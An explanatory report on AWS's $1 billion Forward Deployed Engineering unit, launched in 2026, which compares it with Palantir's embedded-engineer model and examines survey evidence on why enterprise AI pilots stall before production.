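# The AWS Forward Deployed Engineering unit: how Amazon's $1 billion AI deployment service works

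## What AWS announced on 30 June 2026

AWS Forward Deployed Engineering (AWS FDE) is a business unit of Amazon Web Services, the part of Amazon that rents out computing, storage and AI services. The unit sends small teams of engineers into customer organisations, where they build AI systems alongside the customer's staff and then leave. AWS announced the unit on 30 June 2026 and committed $1 billion to it. Francessca Vasquez, AWS's vice president of Frontier AI Engineering and Services, leads it.

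### AWS, agents and engineers

A company that uses AWS runs its software and keeps its data on Amazon's machines, and pays for what it uses instead of buying servers. AWS has been in this business since 2006, according to Amazon's *AWS announces Generative AI Partner Innovation Alliance* (2024). It is the largest firm of its kind, with 28 percent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 20 percent for Microsoft and 15 percent for Google Cloud, according to market data cited in CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners' 'Clear' Path Ahead*. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*, so $1 billion is about two days' sales.

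AWS also sells AI, increasingly in the form of agents. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks of several steps, using other software as its tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can act on the answers. AWS (2025) describes agents as systems that "perceive, reason, and act with minimal human oversight". One AWS guide for manufacturers describes an agent that manages parts in a car plant. The agent monitors stock levels, raises an alert when a part runs low, finds the fastest or cheapest supplier, and creates the purchase order. It also compares the sequence in which parts are due with the production schedule, and flags a gap before the line has to stop.

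An agent that can spend a factory's money needs more care than one that only talks. The same guide warns that builders are "back to demo-ware" if they fail at any of six tasks: building the agent, testing it, deploying it, securing it, observing it, and governing it once there are many like it.

That gap between a demonstration and a dependable system separates a pilot from production. A pilot is a limited trial that the business does not yet depend on. In production, the system does real work on real data and people rely on the result. Sri Elaprolu, who directed the AWS team that came before AWS FDE, set a slightly higher bar. He told Kell (2025), in *Amazon's AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers*, that the system must be live and "driving real business outcomes".

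At the end of 2025, GoDaddy, a company that registers web addresses, had one AI project in production and another still in pilot. The first tests several AI models to find which best predicts sales for the small businesses GoDaddy serves. The second suggests a web address together with a matching image. Jing Xi, GoDaddy's vice president of applied AI, told Kell that the company wanted to be surer of the second project's design and was wary of a full launch because the search feature affects revenue. So a pilot can work well and still not launch because the company isn't ready to risk revenue on it. Elaprolu also said that a system can go live and still lose its expected return because too few people use it.

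A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a supplier's software engineer who works inside a customer's organisation and writes production code there. Palantir, a data-analysis company, invented the role. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, describes people who sit with the client, "navigate internal politics" and write the code that makes a model useful. In an AWS job advertisement on the job board AbilityLinks, the engineer's duties also include owning the result from prototype to full-scale deployment, helping to run the system, and turning their work into patterns that other AWS teams can reuse.

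The last requirement matters to people who are strict about who counts as a forward deployed engineer (FDE). Ray Wang, chief executive of the analyst firm Constellation Research, complains of "fake FDEs" who are really sales staff, and says a real one carries the customer's needs back into the supplier's product. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) leaves open whether the AWS programme meets the older Palantir standard, under which one person understood both the technology and the client's industry. Brian Mitchell, a product director at AWS, told the firm that the programme would have that industry knowledge and that AWS was still working out the details.

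### The announcement in Washington

AWS launched the unit at its Washington, D.C. Summit, a free public-sector event that ran from 29 June to 1 July. Bensinger reports that the $1 billion for the unit is an "initial" commitment. AWS plans to increase the staff from hundreds of engineers to thousands. According to Amazon's summary of the summit, AWS also offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for moving their systems to its cloud, but that offer is unrelated to AWS FDE.

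Vasquez told Channel Dive that the organisation is "a separate business unit within AWS, not a standalone company". OpenAI and Anthropic had both set up ventures with outside investors that spring. AWS pays for its unit from Amazon's own balance sheet, as The Next Web (2026) noted. Mitchell described the engineers as an extension of AWS's core engineering, not a separate consulting arm. Vasquez wrote in the announcement on Amazon's news site that many of them build AWS's own AI services. If that remains true as the unit grows, customers will work with engineers who helped build the products, and those engineers will see where the products fail in use. Customers will also be taking advice from a company with an interest in selling them its own cloud services.

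The intended customers are organisations that have finished experimenting with AI and want it to run business processes. Vasquez singled out regulated industries, financial services and government, where systems must meet requirements for security and control over data before they may run. Mitchell added health care. But the organisations AWS named at the launch were two sports leagues, an airline, an electronics maker, a car-software company and a research institute, with no bank, hospital or government agency among them.

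Vasquez made three promises about how the unit would work.

**Agents do much of the building.** AWS calls the model "agentic-first". Its engineers bring agents that speed up every phase of a project, while people check and steer the work. Vasquez told CIO Dive that the phrase also means agents keep running in the customer's business after the engineers leave. A unit could use agents to build quickly and still deliver agents that a bank can't trust with its accounts.

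Vasquez told The Stack that customers wanted engineers who could take agents "from pilot to production in days, not months". AWS plans engagements of 45 days, though Mitchell said some would run longer and others shorter. By November Julia Chen, who runs AWS's core partner business, was telling Haranas that AWS expected projects to reach production in 45 to 90 days, whether its own engineers or its partners did the work. Since 90 days is about three months, "weeks, not many months" would be a fairer description of the offer, which would still be attractive to a large company.

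Vasquez wrote that over the course of a project, the customer's engineers go "from observers to co-builders to autonomous operators". AWS leaves behind the working system, technical documents, operating instructions, trained staff and a knowledge graph, which is a database of the things the business deals with and the links between them. These are meant to keep the customer from depending permanently on outside help. Mitchell told Constellation Research that the engineers would probably stay engaged with customers to take on further projects. The two statements are compatible, since a customer may run its first system unaided and hire AWS again for the next. But outsiders will find it hard to check whether AWS has kept its promise, because a customer could return whether it is satisfied or dependent.

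Vasquez told Bensinger that AWS would judge the unit by how quickly customers develop a new product or learn new skills with its help. This measures speed, so it doesn't settle the question of customers' independence either. Testing that would mean checking a year later who repairs the same system when it breaks.

### From a 2017 laboratory to a business unit

AWS had been sending AI specialists to customers for years. Vasquez reported in Channel Dive that the company created a machine learning lab in 2017, which grew into the Generative AI Innovation Center in 2023, and that AWS was now merging the center's team into AWS FDE.

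Amazon created the center in the rush that followed ChatGPT and committed $100 million to it. It opened in June 2023 as a worldwide team of scientists, engineers and business strategists, with no building of its own. A project began with a workshop of several hours for the customer's business leaders, its technologists and the people in charge of its data. Elaprolu told Kell that in some companies these groups had never met to discuss the plan. He wanted them to agree on the problem first, because otherwise "the technology wants to experiment, but the business doesn't care". The team then checked whether the data were good enough, plentiful enough and accessible, and agreed with the customer on what return to expect and by when. After that, employees had to be persuaded to use the result.

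The center expanded its work as the technology changed. In 2024 Elaprolu set up a group solely to adapt AI models to particular customers' needs, mostly in fields such as health care and finance where general models fell short. That year AWS also began teaching the center's methods to selected consulting firms. In July 2025 AWS added a second $100 million, this time for work on agents.

By the end of that year the center had worked with well over 1,000 customers. AWS told Kell that more than 65 percent of its 2025 projects had gone into production, and the center's web page, *Generative AI Innovation Center*, later put the share at 73 percent. Both numbers are AWS's own count and come from customers who already had a specialist team's help, so they are weak evidence of how an average company would fare.

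Much of what AWS announced in June 2026 was already available under the old name. Taimur Rashid, who oversaw the center, called his staff "AI strategists, and forward-deployed engineers" when he spoke to the analyst Zeus Kerravala for SiliconANGLE's *AWS expands its Generative AI Innovation Center with $100M investment* (2025). He said they taught customers as they worked, so that customers could become more self-sufficient. The article gave 45 days as the shortest time to a finished system, and Rashid cited a factory assistant that the manufacturer Jabil had put into use in three weeks. The center's web page lists "forward deployment engineering" among its services, next to a programme called "Quick Live in 45". Cox Automotive, one of the customers AWS named at the 2026 launch, was a client of the center in 2025.

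On AWS's own figures, the speed it advertised in 2026 is roughly the speed of 2023. Kell reported that when the center opened in 2023, a project could take six to eight weeks (42 to 56 days) to reach production, though some fell outside that range. AWS could argue that the jobs have become bigger. In 2023 customers mostly wanted chatbots, whereas Vasquez told Dotson (2026), in *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption*, that the new unit takes on "a true business workflow end-to-end". Handling an insurance claim from the first call to the payment is a larger task than summarising the claim form, and doing it in the same six weeks would be real progress. AWS has not published the project records needed to compare the two.

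AWS managers openly say that the unit continues earlier work. "We've already been doing this for the past three years," Rashid told CRN after the launch. *AWS' $1B FDE Push* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Ruba Borno, who heads AWS's work with partners, as saying that the company "didn't come up with this from scratch".

The new commitment is five times the combined $200 million that AWS announced for the center in 2023 and 2025. The organisation is also new. Vasquez told CNBC, in remarks that Quartz (2026) repeated, that AWS had had the skills for years and was now "getting everybody together in one business unit with a common rubric of deployment". Rashid stressed that software engineers who had built AWS's own services were joining the center's scientists. The newest part of the method is the routine use of agents to build every project. The rest is best understood as an existing service that AWS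 has enlarged, renamed and moved closer to the centre of the company.

### Timeline, June to December 2026

- **30 June:** AWS announces AWS FDE at its Washington, D.C. Summit.
- **First half of July:** AWS (2026) presents the investment to government customers in its public-sector newsletter.
- **15 July:** Anthropic's rival services venture formally launches as Ode with Anthropic, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*.
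- **By late July:** AWS extends the model to consulting firms, which are to build their own teams of AWS-credentialed engineers, as Pinapala, in *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, explains.
- **20 August:** Jonathan Allen, an AWS executive in residence, sets out the service for South African readers in an article by Davison (2026), in *AWS invests $1bn to embed AI-forward engineers*.
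- **6 October:** Haranas reports on three new training pathways, with credentials, for engineers at partner firms.
- **29 November:** AWS unveils the FDE Competency, a mark of approval for partner firms, around the opening of re:Invent, its yearly conference in Las Vegas.
- **2 December:** Stevens (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI*, reports from re:Invent on AWS engineers who work in customers' laboratories on physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines.

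## Why company AI projects stall before production

AWS built the unit on the view that pilots fail when nobody has linked them to a real business workflow, the steps a company follows to get a piece of work done. Francessca Vasquez, who gave this explanation to Channel Dive, also argued that companies need plans for data, security and governance (the rules on what an AI system may do and who checks it) from the start, because adding them after a successful demo is too late.

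Brian Mitchell gave Constellation Research much the same account. He said customers now want networks of agents that carry a whole process across the company, and that "the complexity isn't the model". Most customers, he said, "hit a wall" with integration (connecting agents to the software they already have), governance and daily operation.

Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, described a different problem to reporters at re:Invent in December 2026. She said customers had been adding agents to their existing processes and getting some results, "but not exponential results" (Millward, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026*). She advised them to start from scratch and ask what they would build now, given what agents can do. Her advice is harder to follow than Vasquez's. An engineer can connect an agent to a company's existing processes, but only the company's executives can decide to change how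 it works, and they may need much longer than 45 days.

This diagnosis suits AWS, which sells tools for integration and governance and now the services of engineers to install them. AWS also sells access to AI models, so it has little reason to blame the models. The diagnosis may still be right, but it needs support from people with less to gain from it.

### The 95 percent figure

Channel Dive, like many others, supported the case with the statistic that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on the business. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by Challapally, Pease, Raskar and Chari for NANDA, an MIT Media Lab initiative on AI agents. It spread after Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, wrote in Fortune that 95 percent of pilots "are failing". Technology shares fell that week. Three days later another Fortune article,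 *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), pointed out that this wasn't quite what the research had found.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reread the report in 2026 and found that the headline misdescribed the results. Of the organisations in the study, 60 percent had looked into custom AI tools, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put a tool into successful use. The 95 percent includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded.

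The bar for success was also high. A tool had to show a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and the report defined neither word. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (Penn, 2025) notes that projects were observed for six months. A project that broke even, or was on course to make money in its second year, counted as a failure. The trade publication BigDATAwire similarly objected that pilots with some benefit but no lasting gain in profit were counted as failures. The 5 percent figure covered only custom tools for specific tasks. Staff at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used generative AI for work, mostly through general chatbots, but the figure excluded this use.

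The sample was small. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report itself. The 5 percent figure seems to rest on the interviews alone, which would mean two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 percent, assuming a random sample, and nobody has shown that the sample was random. The research firm Futuriom complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) that the report gives no detail on where the 95 percent came from and very little on who took part.

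Wiblin's last objection is about motive. All four authors were working on AI agents, one at Microsoft and another at a startup. They concluded that business AI lacked memory and could not learn, recommended agent frameworks as the solution, and named NANDA as one of the best ways to achieve it.

According to BigDATAwire, the report found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, against 33 percent for those that companies built alone. This supports AWS's case more than the report's famous finding does. Both rates are above the one in four that Wiblin calculated, so the report must have been counting something different. The gap may also reflect which companies choose to hire help. I think the finding justifies further study, but I would not base a $1 billion programme on it.

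Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found the opposite when it surveyed companies that had already begun using AI. Only 2.5 percent reported a failed project or a negative return. The reported failure rate can be 95 percent or 2.5 percent depending on who asks and how, so neither figure is much use to a company deciding whether it needs AWS's engineers.

### What the surveys of 2026 found

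Larger surveys give a better idea of how far companies have got. Four of these are McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the research firm Gartner (2026), Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) and KPMG's quarterly poll of American executives. All four firms paid for their own surveys and sell advice to companies that are adopting AI.

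| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Scaling AI agents | 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion; 22% of smaller ones |
| Gartner | 1,303 people, January–April 2026 | Has scaled AI across several business units, or is "AI-first" | 22% |
| Deloitte | More than 3,200 leaders, published January 2026 | Has moved at least 40% of AI experiments into production | 25% |
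| KPMG | American executives, third quarter of 2026 | "Building, testing, or deploying" agents | 62% |

None of these figures exactly measures the share of companies with an agent in production. KPMG's 62 percent would include a company with a single pilot, although KPMG elsewhere describes the same number as deployment. McKinsey's figure comes closest, and it suggests that most companies, even among the largest, were not yet using agents widely by the middle of 2026. The share of large organisations with agents in wide use had risen from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share of smaller ones had stayed the same.

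A lack of money doesn't seem to hold the others back. In Gartner's survey, 85 percent of business function leaders planned to spend more on AI in 2026, and about 11 percent of organisations did not know what their function had spent the year before. Wide use doesn't guarantee a return either. Only 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings.

Surveys of the obstacles mostly support AWS's account. Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026). Integration was the most common obstacle at 46 percent, followed by data quality at 42 percent and the difficulty of changing how people work at 39 percent. Anthropic sells AI models, so the caution about AWS applies to it as well. Early in 2026, KPMG (2026) found that 65 percent of American respondents had trouble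 extending AI to more uses and 62 percent lacked skills. Both figures had roughly doubled in one quarter, but KPMG had merged the American poll into a new global one at the same time, which may explain part of the increase.

The best evidence against AWS's sales pitch comes from engineers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 such systems. In the survey, 38 percent named core technical performance (reliability, robustness and scalability) as their top development priority, while 17 percent named compliance and 3 percent governance. Amazon was one of about a dozen companies that supported the study with gifts, so a result that weakens its pitch is easier to believe.

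Some of the disagreement depends on who is answering. Engineers think about whether the agent works, while executives think about whether they can release it. "Reliability" also covers some of what Mitchell calls integration. In their interviews, Pan and colleagues found three recurring causes of unreliable agents: teams could not test enough of the situations the agent might face, errors grew as tasks became more complex, and old software and its security rules limited what the agent could do. The third cause is the one Mitchell describes. The second depends partly on the model, and models have improved a great deal since the study ended in November 2025. But a better model can also cause problems. One team had to keep an old model running beside the new one because the upgrade broke the way its agent worked.

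Mitchell is right that integration is hard, but too quick to dismiss the question of whether agents get things right. Engineers cope by limiting what agents do on their own. In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 16 of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out the sequence of work in advance. These systems are much simpler than the networks of agents Mitchell describes. More companies are now attempting such networks. KPMG's figure for companies with multi-agent systems, including those still in development, rose from 6 to 25 percent in one quarter.

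### The obstacles in one invented case

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to settle claims for burst pipes. The agent should read the claim, check the policy, look at the photographs, work out a payment and send the money. In a pilot, it does this well on 200 old claims that somebody has sorted into a folder.

In production, the documents are spread across several places instead of one folder. The policy is on a thirty-year-old mainframe, the photographs are in another system, and the plumber's invoice is in an employee's inbox. An embedded engineer can connect these sources, and is probably better placed to do so than anyone else involved. But the engineer can't authorize the agent to read a claim in which the customer mentions an illness. Pan and colleagues found that 69 percent of deployed agents retrieve confidential data, so the question will come up. One team in their study, which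 worked with medical records, relied on a contract that barred the model's supplier from training on those records, and someone at the insurer has to approve terms like these.

Another difficulty is that staff follow rules they have never written down. The policy covers "sudden" leaks, but experienced claims handlers also pay for a slow leak if it was behind a wall where the customer could not have seen it. An agent that follows the policy literally will refuse those claims, and a checker that has only the policy will agree. An engineer who sits with the handlers for a week has a good chance of noticing this, which I think is the best reason to have engineers work on site. The engineer can then add the rule to a semantic layer, the software that stores the meaning of a company's data.

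But perhaps the northern office pays for hidden leaks and the southern office does not. The head of claims, not the engineer, has to choose between the two practices, and one costs more. If the insurer started from White's blank piece of paper, it would face a bigger question, whether to investigate small leaks at all, and management would have to decide that too.

Setting an agent's permissions is partly a technical matter and partly a business decision. The agent needs to read files to recommend a payment, but it needs access to the insurer's money to make one. In May Gartner (2026) warned that agents are most likely to fail where organisations don't separate what an agent is able to do from how much access they give it. The firm predicted that 40 percent of enterprises would demote or withdraw autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they noticed only after something went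 wrong. The forecast comes from a company that sells advice on the subject, but the distinction is useful. Engineers can limit an agent to reading, or give it the same access as the employee it works for, and teams in Pan's study did both. They can also build a cap on payments, but the insurer has to decide whether it should be $500 or $5,000. In KPMG's American poll, 49 percent of organisations reported that they had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone.

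Testing may be the slowest part. A programmer can find out within minutes whether new code runs and passes its tests, but there is no similarly quick test for a claims agent's decisions. Pan and colleagues describe a team whose insurance approval agent made mistakes that the team discovered only through financial losses or delays for patients. The invented insurer might not learn that it wrongly refused a claim until a complaint arrived three months later, and it might never learn that it wrongly paid one.

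The usual remedy is a collection of past cases with agreed right answers. Engineers can assemble the cases and run the agent on them, but the experienced handlers must supply the answers, and their managers must free them from other work. Two of the teams in Pan's study spent months collecting and labelling data. Fifteen of the 20 had no such collection and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. A 45-day project could easily have to rely on those methods too unless the insurer starts preparing the cases before the engineers arrive.

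Companies may be growing warier of automated tests. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56 percent either let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Such a large drop in one month might be partly due to a different set of respondents, and the question concerned software changes, which are easier to test than insurance claims. If the insurer also doubts automated tests, it will keep people checking the agent's decisions and save less money than it expected from the pilot.

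If an AI agent refuses a valid insurance claim, a family may have to pay for its own new ceiling. A forward-deployed engineer can make sure the company has a record of what the agent read and did, and can build a way to switch it off, but can't take responsibility for the refusal. Forrester's analysts liken these engineers to training wheels. Because the engineers leave, the person who answers for the agent has to be someone who stays. According to The Datatech Times' *KPMG* (2026), 54 percent of organisations worldwide place accountability for AI with their top executives.

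Companies that get returns from AI tend to have settled such matters. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries, found that 86 percent of organisations with established returns had a formal system for managing AI across departments, against 31 percent of those still experimenting. The system may have followed the success, since a company with one small pilot hardly needs one. Still, the insurer would be wise to name the person responsible, set the payment cap and choose between its two offices before the 45 days begin, because the engineers can do little but wait for these decisions.

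## Palantir's forward-deployed engineers, the model AWS followed

Palantir began in 2003 by building software to help American intelligence agencies investigate terrorism. The company decided early that its engineers could not understand this work from an office in California, so it sent them to the customer. AWS adopted the practice in 2026, the first large cloud company to do so, as Constantin noted in *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* (2026). Palantir has about twenty years of experience with embedded engineers and published detailed accounts in 2020, so its history is a better guide to the practice than AWS's first five months.

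### Where the role came from

Palantir's founders knew nobody in the intelligence world, so they built a demonstration to show people, the newsletter writer shivanathd writes in *The Difference Between a Forward Deployed Engineer and a Consultant*. Soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq were mapping networks of bomb-makers by hand, according to Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), which the company filed before listing its shares. Early employees often worked from military bases and ships. That is why the title "forward-deployed engineer" sounds military, according to *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* by Fourth Age, a consulting firm that specialises in Palantir's software.

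The title also raised the standing of some existing staff. According to Hollands (2026) in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, Palantir gave it in 2011 to its solutions and integration engineers, who usually rank low in a software company. Fourth Age dates the title several years earlier. Palantir also called these engineers Deltas, after the army's Delta Force. Hollands thinks the name "sounded ridiculous, and it worked brilliantly". Until 2016 the company had more Deltas than software engineers, according to Salesforce.

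That ratio is less surprising given that Palantir had little finished software to deploy for a long time. Ganesh (2026), in *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Kepler*, recalls that the field engineers' first problem around 2013 was that the product did not yet exist. Meurer (2026), who also worked at Palantir, writes in *The Dirty Secret of Forward Deployed Engineering* that the job began as keeping customers' installations running and grew into delivering the results customers wanted.

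### Echoes, Deltas and Devs

Palantir sends two kinds of people to a customer. A Delta writes the code, and a deployment strategist, called an Echo, works out what the organisation is trying to do, who has to agree, and whether the staff will use the result. Other engineers, called Devs, build the platform for all customers. The software vendor Oxagile points out that Deltas and Devs both work on production software, but a Delta starts from one customer's problem, while a Dev starts from the plan for the platform.

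At the insurer handling the burst-pipe claims, the Delta would connect the agent to the thirty-year-old mainframe. The Echo would ask the head of claims which office's rule on hidden leaks the agent should follow.

In practice the two jobs overlapped. Qureshi's *Reflections on Palantir* describes his eight years at the company from 2015, when nearly everyone had the title of forward-deployed engineer. He still owned Palantir shares when he wrote it, which gives him some reason to admire the company. Teams of four or five people worked in the customer's offices three or four days a week, while product engineers rarely visited.

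For his first big customer, Airbus, Qureshi moved to Toulouse for a year and worked in the factory. Airbus's chief executive wanted to build the A350 faster. An A350 has five million parts, and hundreds of teams in four countries work on it. Palantir's engineers put work orders, missing parts and quality faults on one screen, where workers could see what other teams were doing and search for earlier fixes for similar faults. Airbus quadrupled its production rate while keeping its standards, and Qureshi thinks the software helped. It is impossible to tell how much, because this was only one factory and it was already trying hard to speed up.

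In an interview excerpted by Lenny Distilled (2025), Qureshi described holding meetings on Monday, building something that night, showing it to somebody on Tuesday and improving it on Tuesday night. A team could complete four or five of these rounds a week. Customers who had waited years for other contractors noticed when a few people in their twenties produced something usable in a week or two.

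Getting hold of the data could be much slower. Some departments owed their position in the company to their control of important records, so they had little wish to share them. Qureshi remembers customers buying pilots of eight to 12 weeks and the team spending all of that time on getting access, with a scramble in the last week to have anything to show. Palantir built strict access controls into its software, which addressed the departments' real worries about security. The rest of the problem was office politics, and a Delta who couldn't handle that was unlikely to get any data.

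### How work for one customer became a product

Palantir let its field engineers write code for their own customer without considering any others. The code could be untidy or useless elsewhere as long as it solved that customer's problem. Product engineers then had to turn it into something Palantir could sell to other customers.

Suppose field teams at a bank, a hospital and a car maker each spend their first month copying data out of SAP, a widely used program for running a business. Each team hurriedly writes its own script, and the scripts break easily. The product engineers see that all three scripts do nearly the same job, so they write one reliable tool for it. A fourth team, at an airline, installs the tool and can start on the airline's own problem in the first week. That team soon needs something the tool can't do, so the product engineers work on that next.

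Palantir's real version of this tool was called Magritte. The product engineers made another, Contour, for charts, and a third, Workshop, for quickly building web applications. At first only Palantir's staff used them, since they were too rough for customers. They grew into Foundry, the data platform Palantir released in 2016, and by 2024 it brought in more than half of the company's revenue, according to Qureshi.

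Palantir also required its product managers to have first succeeded as forward-deployed engineers, Nabeel S. Qureshi told Lenny's Podcast. Software engineers rotated between product work and field work, and Palantir told investors in 2020 that those in the field were "effectively an arm of our research and development efforts".

If the product engineers never write the shared tool, the fourth team spends its first month copying data, as the other three did. The company can then take on more customers only by hiring more engineers, as a consultancy does. Fourth Age likewise argues that without a core product, even brilliant builders produce work that "scale[s] only by adding more hours". Bai, an engineer at Anthropic, adds in *Forward Deployed Engineering 101* (2026) that the model is worthwhile only with shared building blocks and a clear boundary between customer work and product development.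 Without that boundary, a large customer could also take up the product engineers' time, leaving nobody to turn customer work into shared tools.

Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) argued that fitting software to a customer's particular situation takes people and that there is "typically not much to generalize from customer to customer", so Palantir could become profitable only if it greatly reduced the cost of this work. The objection holds for only some of the work. SAP is much the same in a bank and an airline, but the unwritten rule about leaks behind walls is specific to the insurer, and engineers will have to discover the next customer's rules on site. A good platform gives them more time to discover these rules but can't do it for them.

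What Palantir learns from one customer may also improve the product it sells to that customer's rivals. The customer keeps its data, but Palantir told investors that it puts its understanding of a customer's operations, and of the customer's whole sector, back into the platform "for the benefit of all of our customers".

### What the 2020 filing shows

In its filing, Palantir sorted customers into three phases, Acquire, Expand and Scale, and gave the contribution margin for each. Contribution margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of delivering the software and of sales and marketing, excluding stock-based compensation. It is useful here because both costs include field engineers' work.

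| Phase | Palantir's definition | 2019 revenue | 2019 contribution | Same customers, first half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Under $100,000 of revenue in the year | $0.6 million | Loss of $65.4 million | $18.8 million in revenue, loss of $13.9 million |
| Expand | Over $100,000, and the account loses money | $176.3 million | −43% | $160.5 million in revenue, margin of 35% |
| Scale | Over $100,000, and the account makes money | $565.7 million | 55% | $296.3 million in revenue, margin of 68% |

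In the Acquire phase, Palantir paid for most of the pilots itself. In 2019 it lost more than $100 for every dollar that customers in this phase paid, and many of them never paid much. A quarter of these customers produced 65 percent of the group's revenue in the first half of 2020.

Palantir defined the phases by whether an account made money, so the margin had to rise between Expand and Scale, from −43 to 55 percent, whether or not the method works. The last column is better evidence because it follows the same customers over time. Palantir went from a large loss on customers in the Expand phase to a 35 percent margin in six months, while they paid nearly as much in half a year as in all of 2019. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, since accounts chosen for a bad year usually have a better one next. The pandemic may also have helped by reducing engineers' travel. Qureshi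 remembers travel spending as "out of control" for a long time.

Palantir gave most of the credit to needing fewer engineers and less time to install and run its software. In the second quarter of 2020, new customers could start working with their data after an average of 14 days, less than a fifth of the time a year earlier. For customers with common business systems such as SAP, the time before they could start building applications fell from as many as 45 days to as few as four. A working feedback loop should produce gains like these, but the figures are Palantir's own, and four days is the best case.

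Palantir's model took a long time to pay off. The company spent $1.5 billion on research and development from 2008 to 2019, against total revenue of $3.4 billion, and still had a net loss of $579.6 million in 2019. Its 20 largest customers that year had been with the company for an average of 6.6 years.

Qureshi cites Palantir's gross margin as evidence that it had stopped being a services company. The margin reached 80 percent in 2023, compared with 32 percent at the consultancy Accenture. But gross margin excludes sales and marketing costs, and Palantir recorded some of its engineers' work there. In 2019 its gross margin was already 67 percent, while its contribution margin, which subtracts those costs, was only 21 percent. Palantir's growth since then is stronger evidence. Revenue rose sixfold between 2019 and 2025, to $4.5 billion, while the number of employees grew from 2,391 at the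 end of 2019 to roughly 4,000 when Qureshi wrote in 2024. A firm that sold its engineers' hours would have needed far more people to increase revenue that much.

### Palantir's practice in 2025 and 2026

Palantir now gets customers started much faster. Its 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*, describes "bootcamps" that produce working processes on a customer's real data in days. The bootcamps use AIP, the platform Palantir launched in 2023 to connect AI models to customers' data and operations. Palantir had 954 customers at the end of 2025, up from 125 in the first half of 2020.

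Many Palantir customers pay for their pilots. Palantir's managers gave investors four examples in November 2026, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). A maker of industrial materials paid nearly $3 million for a pilot and then signed a contract worth $29 million a year. A sportswear or athletics company went from $1.6 million to about $21 million, and a maker of home appliances went from $1 million to $3 million and then $15 million. An apparel company attended an "agent camp", bought a $2.5 million pilot, and then signed a contract worth $11.5 million a year. All four made the change within about six months. Palantir chose customers who had stayed, so these examples don't show what share of pilots lead to a contract.

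Palantir's quarterly revenue had by then grown 96 percent in a year, to $2.3 billion, as Gerut reported in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). Demand for AI has risen for everybody, so the deployment method doesn't explain all of the growth. But Palantir's largest customers kept buying more, and the average amount paid by the top 20 rose from $24.8 million in 2019 to $146 million in the year to September 2026.

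Palantir has also automated part of the Delta's job. Palantir's *Announcements* (2025) introduced a test version of an agent called AI FDE, released in November. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent connects data, writes functions or changes the ontology, the formal list of things the business deals with and how they relate. The agent has only the user's access, and people can review its changes on a separate copy before they take effect. According to Palantir's *AI FDE*, the product's documentation, the agent works by operating Foundry. It therefore depends on years of earlier work by product engineers, and it cannot spend a week with claims handlers observing how they work.

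When software is cheaper to build, smaller contracts can justify sending engineers to the customer. The summary of Qureshi's interview on Lenny's Newsletter suggests that AI tools make the model workable for contracts of $250,000, where it once took $5 million. If that is right, a supplier can afford to send engineers to many more companies for much shorter stays, as AWS proposes to do.

Palantir was still advertising about four dozen forward-deployed jobs in September 2026, some of them tied to a single client such as Intel or NATO, according to *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). In a blog post that August, one of its executives boasted that the company had taken the best engineers and "ejected them from the comfort of a Palo Alto office".

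### How AWS's version differs

AWS sends pods of five or six engineers, about the size of Qureshi's teams, and the customer owns what they build, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon launches $1B Forward Deployed Engineering unit* (2026). Most other features of the AWS and Palantir services differ.

| | Palantir | AWS FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | No standard limit; a year at Airbus for Qureshi, days for a bootcamp | About 45 days, depending on the project |
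| Product deployed | Palantir's own platforms, mainly Foundry and AIP | Agents and workflows made for the customer, running on AWS |
| Who owns the result | The customer owns its data and pays to use Palantir's software | The customer owns the code, agents and workflows |
| How lessons return to the product | Engineers rotate between field and product work; product engineers generalise what the field builds | AWS asks its engineers to pass lessons to its services and to build reusable tools |
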